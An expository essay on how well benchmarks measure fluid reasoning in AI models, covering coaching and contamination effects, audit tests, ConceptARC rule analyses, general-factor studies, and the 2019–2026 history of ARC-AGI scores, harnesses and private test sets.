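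When used to rank models, the method works much as the score model predicts for thorough and equal coaching. Among the older models, the amount of computation explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after 64,000 examples. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 had looked very different before the extra training, but after it, all three model families improved with computation at almost the same rate.

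Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and in time everyone took it up. This policy is sensible for a race or a test of arithmetic, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of fluid reasoning, because it makes the comparison fair by ensuring that the puzzles are new to none of the models. It also requires retraining every model, which outside researchers often cannot do with commercial ones.

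### Coaching a model and coaching a person

These results look a lot like those of coaching experiments on people, such as Schneider and colleagues' experiment with a video about matrix rules. In both cases, the scores remain useful for comparing test-takers who had the same preparation but become misleading for comparing test-takers whose preparation differed.

Getting used to a test's format matters far more for models than for people, who gain almost nothing from seeing the format in advance because they can follow instructions the first time. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may score no better than chance on questions whose answers it has in some sense stored. Some training on the task makes such a model's score more accurate, just as a retake would for a person who had misunderstood the instructions.

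Researchers can train one copy of a model and compare it with an untouched copy, whereas a psychologist needs hundreds of volunteers and a control group. But a psychologist can usually find people who have never seen a matrix problem. Nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model has seen, so there may be no score from before it saw such problems to compare with.

The comparison fails most seriously on transfer. The adults in the working memory experiments improved at little beyond the exercises, but they already had a lifetime of general learning behind them. Everything a language model can do comes from its design and its training, so some training must have produced its general abilities. The near-zero transfer seen in these adults is therefore a poor estimate of how much training on puzzles improves a model's reasoning.

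### Fresh tests beside old ones

Education researchers had a way to measure inflated scores long before language models existed. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district that used its test results to put pressure on schools. They gave the pupils unfamiliar tests of the same reading and maths content that the district's usual tests covered. The pupils seemed to know much less on the unfamiliar tests. Researchers call a test used in this way an audit test.

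Critics thought the evidence was thin. *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the researchers identified neither the district nor the tests. Without that information, readers can't check whether the two tests were equally hard. An audit depends on equal difficulty, which the ImageNet team found hard to achieve.

One way to separate the effect of preparation from a difference in difficulty is to include a model that cannot have prepared for either test. Suppose a model finished before the old test came out scores 60% on the old test and 55% on the new one, while a recent model scores 85% and 70%. The older model's drop suggests that the new test is harder by about 5 points, so preparation would account for the other 10 points of the recent model's 15-point drop. This assumes that a harder test lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less likely to hold when one of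 them scores close to the maximum.

The problems an audit can detect also depend on how similar the new test is to the old one. If both use grid puzzles, the audit will still detect a model that has memorised the old items, but it will miss skill limited to grid puzzles, because that skill raises both scores. An audit with a different kind of puzzle can detect either problem, but a low score might only mean that the new puzzles require some other ability.

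GSM1k is an audit of GSM8K that uses new problems designed to match the originals closely. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and that nearly every version in several model families did worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to drop further, so contamination was probably part of the cause. But the most advanced models of the time dropped little or not at all, and even the worst affected could solve many of the new problems.

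This fits the 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on GSM8K. A model that had practised hundreds of thousands of problems like those in GSM8K would also do well on GSM1k, because the two benchmarks contain similar problems.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered existing items instead of using new ones. It turned GSM8K problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when the problem included an irrelevant remark. The first result is ambiguous, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The second is more informative, because the remark doesn't change the correct steps. However, both audits date from 2024, and AI models have improved so much at mathematics since then that the results can't be applied to current models.

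*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested 2025 models on the same puzzles presented in different ways. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC with 480 tasks, each centred on one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. Language models normally receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the tasks in that form and 29.2% when given pictures. People given pictures solved 73%.

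That drop may have occurred because o3 failed to see the puzzles properly, rather than because it could reason only about digits. The models often misjudged even the size of a grid in a picture. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers had to look at more than the answers.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Carpenter and colleagues had asked students to talk aloud while they solved matrices. Beger and colleagues similarly asked each model to write down the rule it had found along with its answer. They then sorted the rules into those the designers had intended, unintended rules that still fitted the worked examples, and rules that didn't fit them.

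One task requires deleting the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ranking the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. This rule worked for the examples, even though the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest values, put them in numerical order and took the second. Its answer was correct, so an ordinary ARC score would have counted it as a success. But its rule, unlike the intended one, might fail if the colours were swapped.

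| Model | Correct grids, digits (%) | Of those, unintended or wrong rule (%) | Correct grids, pictures (%) | Intended rule, pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

On the same 480 puzzles, accuracy scores overstated how often the models had grasped the intended idea when the puzzles were shown as digits, and understated it when they were shown as pictures. With pictures, Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid.

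Among people, only about 7% of correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The researchers could not classify the rules for another 19%, which makes the comparison less certain. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, and people's wording also suggests a real difference, since they wrote more about objects and shapes while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. But people worked from pictures, and nobody has checked whether they would use the same shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles as rows of digits.

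A model might also have made up its written rule afterwards. Beger and colleagues found that rules and answers agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but doesn't prove that the models used them. When they ran a sample of tasks three times, the overall percentages were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only slightly more than half of the cases. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that models have become too closely fitted to ARC-AGI's standard digit code.

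An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad, as the researchers say. In science, a pattern that no human would have looked for can be valuable. But people want to take a high score as a sign that a model will succeed elsewhere, and an unintended rule can undermine that inference. ARC's designers chose concepts that people use everywhere, such as objects and symmetry, so success with those concepts is some reason to expect success elsewhere. A rule about the order of colour codes is useless outside the test, so success with it gives no such reason.

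### Whether gains carry over to other tests

Psychologists came to trust Raven's matrices because people's scores on different tests correlate, and AI researchers have looked for the same pattern in models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% usually found in people.

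Other researchers mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this analysis covered only 29 models.

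The research organisation Epoch AI has built a widely used measure on this pattern, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines Epoch AI's data on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Models need not have taken the same tests, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the older benchmarks have become too easy.

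A single number per model summarizes benchmark scores surprisingly well. The median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, and Epoch AI found it nearly as high between benchmark categories (0.68) as within them (0.79). This could suggest that models have something like g, the general factor in human intelligence, and that a gain on one reasoning test is likely to appear on others.

But the same pattern could arise without any shared ability. Suppose that ten benchmarks test ten unrelated skills, so that practice on one is no help with the rest, and that some developers simply spend more on training for all of them. Write a model's score on each benchmark as

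score = E + u

where E is the developer's overall effort, with a variance of 1, and u is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, with a variance of 0.5. Any two benchmarks then correlate 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, and a single factor accounts for 70% of the variation. These are close to the figures researchers have found for real models, and in this example the factor is nothing but money and attention.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that AI companies work to improve on known benchmarks and train their models on much of the same text, and that either could make scores rise together. Practice is unlikely to have this effect on people's scores, since people don't grow up practising for every part of an intelligence test. Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes up the correlations between scores in any dataset that covers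 a long period.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on many tasks. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all.

There is some evidence for each. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for, as the deep world would lead us to expect. Ilić and Gignac also found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor, and that size accounted for about a quarter of the differences. A larger network might reason better, or might only have absorbed more of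 its training text. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement. Their tests could hardly have settled it, because none measured fluid reasoning well, and two of the three they used for that purpose were maths tests.

A second, much weaker factor in Epoch AI's data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were unusually good at working as agents and worse than expected at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently did not extend to everything else. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern when they summarised each model's ability as a single number. Their method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models' scores on a benchmark that uses images. Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% once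 models specialised in reasoning appeared, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

The distinction may not matter to someone choosing a model for everyday work, because a developer who trains for everything customers want will produce a model that does those things. But it matters a great deal for a test of fluid reasoning, which is supposed to predict success on problems that nobody trained for. Epoch AI suggests checking whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual new benchmark, but admits that nobody can tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

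A more direct method would be to train one copy of a model on a single kind of puzzle, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on tests with quite different content. That would measure how much g rises for each unit of s, which the score model left unspecified. Correlations across finished models cannot measure this, however many models and benchmarks they cover.

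## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Chollet published ARC-AGI in November 2019. He designed it so that developers could not pass just by adding training data or built-in knowledge, and he expected competitors to look for shortcuts. In the seven years since, they have worked on three versions of the test, with large cash prizes on offer. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced the second version on 24 March 2025 and the third on 25 March 2026. AI systems have gone from near-zero to near-top scores faster on each new version than on the one before.

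| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Complete a grid | Complete a harder grid | Play a game without instructions |
| Early AI score | 0% (GPT-3) | Low single digits | 0.5% |
| High AI score | 88% (o3, December 2024) | 91% (Yi-Chia Chen, December 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Time from release | 5 years | 20 months | 5 months |

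The percentages for versions 1 and 2 are the share of tasks solved, whereas those for version 3 measure how efficiently a system plays. The five-month figure for version 3 depends on which result one counts. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, the best score after eight months was 81%.

Two people who attempted the private tasks in version 1 of ARC-AGI solved 97% and 98% of them. For version 2, Chollet and colleagues established that people with no prior training can solve every task, but the average tester solved only about 60%. A score of 100% on version 2 therefore reflects what a group of people can solve between them, and a system that scores 91% has beaten the average tester.

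### Five years on version 1

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the tasks. No entry based on deep learning got above 1%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 solved none of the public tasks. Four years later the record was only 33%, although language models had improved greatly at most other tasks. The organisers concluded that AI systems were getting better at particular tasks without becoming more generally intelligent.

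In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a million-dollar competition. It attracted 1,430 teams, at least seven well-funded start-ups changed their priorities to work on it, and several large companies began their own projects. Within six months of the launch, the record score had risen to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024), a gain of 22 points, compared with 13 in the previous four years. Entrants in 2024 also had much better language models to build on, so the prize money does not explain the whole gain.

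On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize announced that o3, an OpenAI model that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering, had scored much higher than earlier systems. It solved 75% of the tasks at $200 each, and 88% at more than $1,000 each, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about three-quarters of ARC's public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those tasks for people to train on. But it was still training for the kind of task being tested, and because ARC Prize had not tested a copy without that training, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it raised the score. It probably doesn't explain most of the score, because competitors had trained their systems on the same tasks for years and done far worse, though with much less computing power.

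By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 75% at about 49 cents a task, roughly 1/400 of o3's cost for the same score.

Some very small networks have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million parameters (frontier models are thousands of times larger), solves 45% of version 1 and 8% of version 2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes another small network that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and did about equally well. Neither network can do anything except ARC puzzles, so a score of 45% on version 1 is not evidence of general ability unless one knows how the system reached it. One reason small networks can do this well, according to Vakde, is that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles, so a network that has learned those concepts only has to recognise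 and recombine them.

A third small program, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and uses no training set. For each puzzle, it starts from random settings and learns from that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description that fits the worked examples. It solves 20% of version 1's evaluation tasks. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, that may be more impressive than a much higher score from a system that had seen a hundred thousand similar puzzles, though the leaderboard ranks CompressARC lower.

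### Practice puzzles for version 2

Version 2 had the same format but harder tasks, and at its launch the best models solved only a few per cent of them. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams and ended in November with a top score of 24.03%, at a cost of 20 cents a task.

The winning team, NVARC, consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They trained a fairly small open language model, with four billion parameters, on a very large number of puzzles. The data they published include 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. Augmented puzzles are variants of existing puzzles, which developers usually make by rotating grids or swapping colours. The system also used test-time training, adjusting its own parameters on each new task's worked examples before answering. The team combined this model with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

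ARC has about a thousand public training tasks, so NVARC had roughly a hundred synthetic puzzles for each one. The people who set the human baseline had practiced on none of these puzzles, and on average they solved more than twice as many test tasks. NVARC's method is very close to what Chollet described in 2019 as buying skill with data. It was also a legitimate and clever way to win, and test-time training is a real but narrow form of learning from a few examples. But the score of 24.03% isn't adjusted for the practice, so it can't measure learning efficiency.

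Commercial models scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led them at the end of 2025, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a task. The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54%, at about $31 a task, without changing the model. Its software had the model write a program for each puzzle, ran it, sent back errors for correction and combined the results of several attempts. One observer objected that such a system might be useless outside ARC. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the broader system behind it was meant for general use.

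The competition record then nearly quadrupled in a year. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, had solved 91.25% of the private version 2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize had set for its grand prize. Because this was version 2's last year in an official competition, the rules gave the grand prize to the top scorer (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). Chen became the first person to win it (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

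The meaning of the 91.25% score depends heavily on Chen's training data. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each task during the test, but neither news report explains how Chen's system works or what Chen trained it on. The winning code is open source, as it was in 2025, so every entrant in 2026 could start from NVARC's programs and its 103,000 puzzles. If Chen's system relied on training with puzzles like these, the score shows excellent local generalisation, but if it used little beyond the public tasks, the score would be strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar rules efficiently.

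In either case, the system had to run offline and within the competition's limits on computing power, so it could not use a frontier model. A program that small is unlikely to be the most generally able AI system in the world. Yet it scored far higher on this test than the best commercial models had a year earlier, even though those models could also write software and answer questions about law. Ranking competition entries and commercial models together by their scores on this test would therefore badly misrepresent their general ability.

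### Overfitting without seeing the test

ARC Prize had itself warned that the scores were becoming harder to interpret. Both grid versions used private tasks for official scoring, to stop developers from training on the answers. In its 2025 review, the foundation said this protection was no longer enough. A model can now overfit a test without seeing its private tasks, if those tasks are too similar to public ones and the model has trained on a lot of public material. ARC Prize believed this was happening to versions 1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

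The evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. But the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, both of which match ARC's colour code. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data and recognised the format from the layout of the numbers.

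That establishes that the model had seen ARC material, but it is little evidence of how much this helped. ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, as have thousands of programs, papers and forum posts about them, so a model could have picked up the colour code by accident from ordinary internet text. A model deliberately trained on a million ARC-like puzzles would also know the code, but would have far more test-specific skill. The remark about green could have come from either model. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't reveal the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle, although it might help a model treat a block of 3s as an object.

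ARC Prize conceded that it was "not precisely sure how much" overfitting helped models, but argued that they had made real progress because they could now adapt to tasks further from anything in their training. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols and measuring how far the scores fell would give a rough estimate of the effect. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggested that models were too closely fitted to the standard digits. But such a check would detect only dependence on the digits, because a model that had learned the usual kinds of ARC rule from practice could still apply them when the symbols changed.

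### Games without instructions

For version 3, ARC Prize abandoned the grid puzzles that developers had learned to mass-produce. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small handmade games, each divided into levels. Anyone can play 25 of them online, and the foundation keeps the rest unpublished.

At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and chooses from a set of actions. The player has to discover which shapes are objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player must turn a container to face the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The games rely on the same core knowledge as the earlier versions and use no words or cultural symbols.

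The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent used on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, then combines the results across levels and games. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, and less if it finishes them all but takes more actions. The score is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a count of solved puzzles is, because an agent that needs more experience within the game scores lower. However, it doesn't account for the experience the agent had before the game.

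At least two people without special training solved each game, but the baseline is demanding. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 50% does about as well as the average tester.

The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.51%. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of their play to find out why. The models often identified what an action did but not its purpose. In the paint game, Opus had found how to turn and dip the container by its sixth move, but it never combined the two actions. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted moves as a result.

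Opus also won a level using a false theory, that clicking teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and made no progress. Beger and colleagues had found similar lucky successes in grid puzzles. Using a sequence of levels reduces the effect of such luck, since a wrong theory usually fails eventually.

The confusion with Breakout suggests that general knowledge of video games didn't help models much, and at this stage it may have hurt their performance. Practice on games built to resemble ARC's would help more. A developer could produce such games in bulk, much as NVARC produced puzzles, and a model can learn well from a game because the game shows whether the model has won.

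### A score that was too low

In July 2026 OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test companies' models. The score was a record at the time, but it puzzled OpenAI because the same model had just solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in graph theory, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

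OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) blamed the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test, for the model's low scores. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the game record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

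OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its own products.

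Some coverage made the effect look larger than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with its old 7.8% and with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the 38.3% came from the public games, on which Sol had scored 13.3% even with the old harness. The settings therefore nearly tripled its score, while the comparison with 7.8% suggests that they almost quintupled it. Opus 5's result presumably came from the harder, unpublished games, since it had quadrupled the record of 7.8%. Sol's higher score therefore doesn't show that it played better than Opus 5.

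ARC Prize replied that its official scores use the same setup for every company's model, without special settings, to make comparisons fair. It had also chosen a simple harness so that the models' weaknesses would be easy to see. Chollet nevertheless accepted much of OpenAI's point. He thought software "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, should remain prohibited, but he accepted general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC. He was willing to let companies use different settings as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

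It seems fair to let a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. If a test erases the model's reasoning after every move, a poor score may reflect forgetting more than an inability to learn the rules.

Custom software carries the opposite risk, because its designers may do part of the reasoning themselves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes the model write a program simulating each game, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With two Claude models, the harness reached 99% on the public games when the official record was 7.8%. Part of that figure comes from selection, since the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. More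 importantly, people had worked out a general method for learning the rules of such games and built it into the software. The benefit of a custom harness can also be narrow. On games its designers had not seen, an earlier one scored 97% in one and 0% in another with the same model.

### From 7.8% to 100%

ARC Prize soon began to report results under both conditions. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. A second one, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives the following scores on the semi-private games, with total costs here rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

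| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points. It also made the test cheaper, because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. At that setting it should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so access to a fuller record of the game probably accounted for much of the adapter's benefit.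 Under the standard harness, the model may have used most of its extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had known a few moves earlier.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin points out that these results came from different harnesses. With the same kind of harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in about two months. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Zeng and colleagues had built much the same method into their software for earlier models, but Astra adopted it without being told to.

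In the 4 December results reported by Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. The team Tufa Labs won the separate competition for systems that run offline, with 72.56%.

Reporting scores under both conditions is more informative than reporting either alone, but it doesn't produce a neutral ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapter. The smaller gap is partly a ceiling effect, because no model can score above 100%. But a model trained to rely on retained reasoning will also lose more from a harness that discards it than a model that has learned to write good notes. Two equally able models could then have different expected scores with the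 same harness, which violates measurement invariance.

The adapter gives the better estimate of a model's level because it is closer to the conditions under which people played. But the best models now score so close to 100% with it that their scores are no longer much help in telling which of them learns unfamiliar games most efficiently.

### Two readings of the rise

Preparation clearly accounted for much of the scores of the small systems that entered the competitions on versions 1 and 2. NVARC needed 103,000 synthetic puzzles to solve a quarter of version 2, and networks that can do nothing else have solved nearly half of version 1. The effect of preparation on frontier models' scores is harder to judge, because these models were improving at almost everything during the same months.

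The models' results when version 3 came out seem at first to support the sceptics. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model solved more than a third of version 2, and one with extra software solved over half. Three months later, the best model score on version 3 was 0.5%, although untrained people could play its games. If the version 2 scores had measured a general ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, the models would probably have done better on version 3.

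The design of the test caused some of the drop, however. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Each new version therefore concentrates on what models do worst, which partly explains a score near zero on its first day. The harness and the strict efficiency score lowered the early results further. The drop shows that skill at grid puzzles didn't carry over to this kind of game, but it exaggerates how badly models did on unfamiliar tasks in general.

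The main evidence for general ability is that scores then rose in the standard condition. The best score went from 0.5% to 81% in eight months, and models from three companies improved. A more helpful harness cannot explain a rise within that condition, unless ARC Prize's changes to the standard harness mattered more than they appear to have. The speed of the rise is not suspicious in itself, because players must finish one level to reach the next, and a modest improvement that gets a model past an early obstacle can let it reach most of a game.

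AI systems also solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics during those months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers pointed to OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They thought such work required the same abilities as version 3: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Nobody could have obtained those proofs by practising on puzzle games, so at least some of the improvement in 2026 did not come from preparing for ARC.

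It is less clear whether the abilities behind the proofs also raised the game scores. ARC Prize had argued a year earlier that AI systems could reliably master any domain if the model had enough knowledge of it and the answers could be checked. Mathematics meets both conditions, and so do games that a developer has generated for practice. A company could therefore have produced both results by training separately for each, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Success at proofs also doesn't guarantee a high game score. GPT-5.6 Sol had settled a famous conjecture, but even with its memory restored it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

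Information about training would help more than further scores. OpenAI's article on Sol explains the harness settings in detail and lists other games the model had beaten, but does not mention whether OpenAI had trained it on games like ARC's. Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2 is some evidence of transfer, because the card game came out after Sol's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, so much of it would have been familiar.

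General improvement probably accounts for a good part of the frontier models' rise on version 3, since it would be surprising if systems that could prove the Riemann hypothesis had become no better at working out the rules of a small game. But how much it accounts for is unknown, and that affects what one can conclude from the score. Constantin reports that OpenAI declared the beginning of the era of artificial general intelligence on the strength of Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize said it was making no such claim. The result does support the more limited conclusion that Astra, given a working memory of its own thoughts, learns the rules of small grid games at least about as efficiently as people do.

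## What private test sets protect against

The official ARC-AGI scores come from tasks that ARC Prize has never published, so nobody can build the solutions into a program beforehand. ARC Prize demonstrated the risk of publishing tasks in April 2026, with a program it had built itself that scored 95.3% on the 25 public games of version 3. The best official score on that version was then about half a percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the program as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". Presumably people had played the games and written what they learned into the software, which would be little use on games they had never seen.

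### How ARC Prize keeps its tasks secret

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out three tiers of task:

- Public tasks, which anyone can download, study and train on.
- Semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. These models run on outside companies' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the tasks out to get answers back.
- Private tasks, which only a few trusted parties can see. ARC Prize uses them for the final ranking in its competitions, where the entries run offline.

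Chollet and colleagues call the fully private tasks "theoretically free from leakage". The semi-private tasks depend on ARC Prize's agreements with companies, which require zero data retention, meaning that a company keeps neither the tasks nor the model's answers. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model that looked something up could send part of a task across the internet. It takes donations from AI companies but gives no sponsor access to unpublished tasks. It still expects the semi-private tasks to leak a little over time, so it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

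Every test exposes the tasks again, so ARC Prize limits whose models it tests. To qualify, a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month. A run cannot cost more than $10,000, but ARC Prize evidently makes exceptions, since its version 3 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $48,000. Other developers can post results on the community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported and come from public tasks.

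ARC Prize may officially test an outside developer's system if its community result stands out. It then compares the system's scores on the public and semi-private tasks, and accepts the result only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points of each other on version 1 of the benchmark, 3 on version 2 and 15 on version 3. The limits differ because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones on version 1, about equally hard on version 2 and harder on version 3. A program that has memorised the public tasks should do much worse on the semi-private ones, which are unpublished, and fail the check.

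The 3-point limit is surprisingly strict. Version 2 has 120 tasks in each set, and a system that can solve half of all such tasks will not get exactly 60 right every time, because some sets happen to suit it better. If ARC Prize had drawn both sets at random, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and nearly two in three systems at this level would fail even without overfitting to either set. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which makes the difference smaller, but probably not small enough for every such system to pass.

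The 15-point limit is too loose to detect memorisation when scores are low. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher. A program that scored 13.3% by memorising the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would also have passed, because the gap is less than 15 points.

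ARC Prize also watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time. The public tasks are already exposed, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well. This check requires an initial gap, which version 2 hardly has, and it fails once models get nearly everything right. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from three companies with exactly 98.5% on version 1. At that level, the two scores will be close whether or not anything has leaked.

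### What happens when items leak

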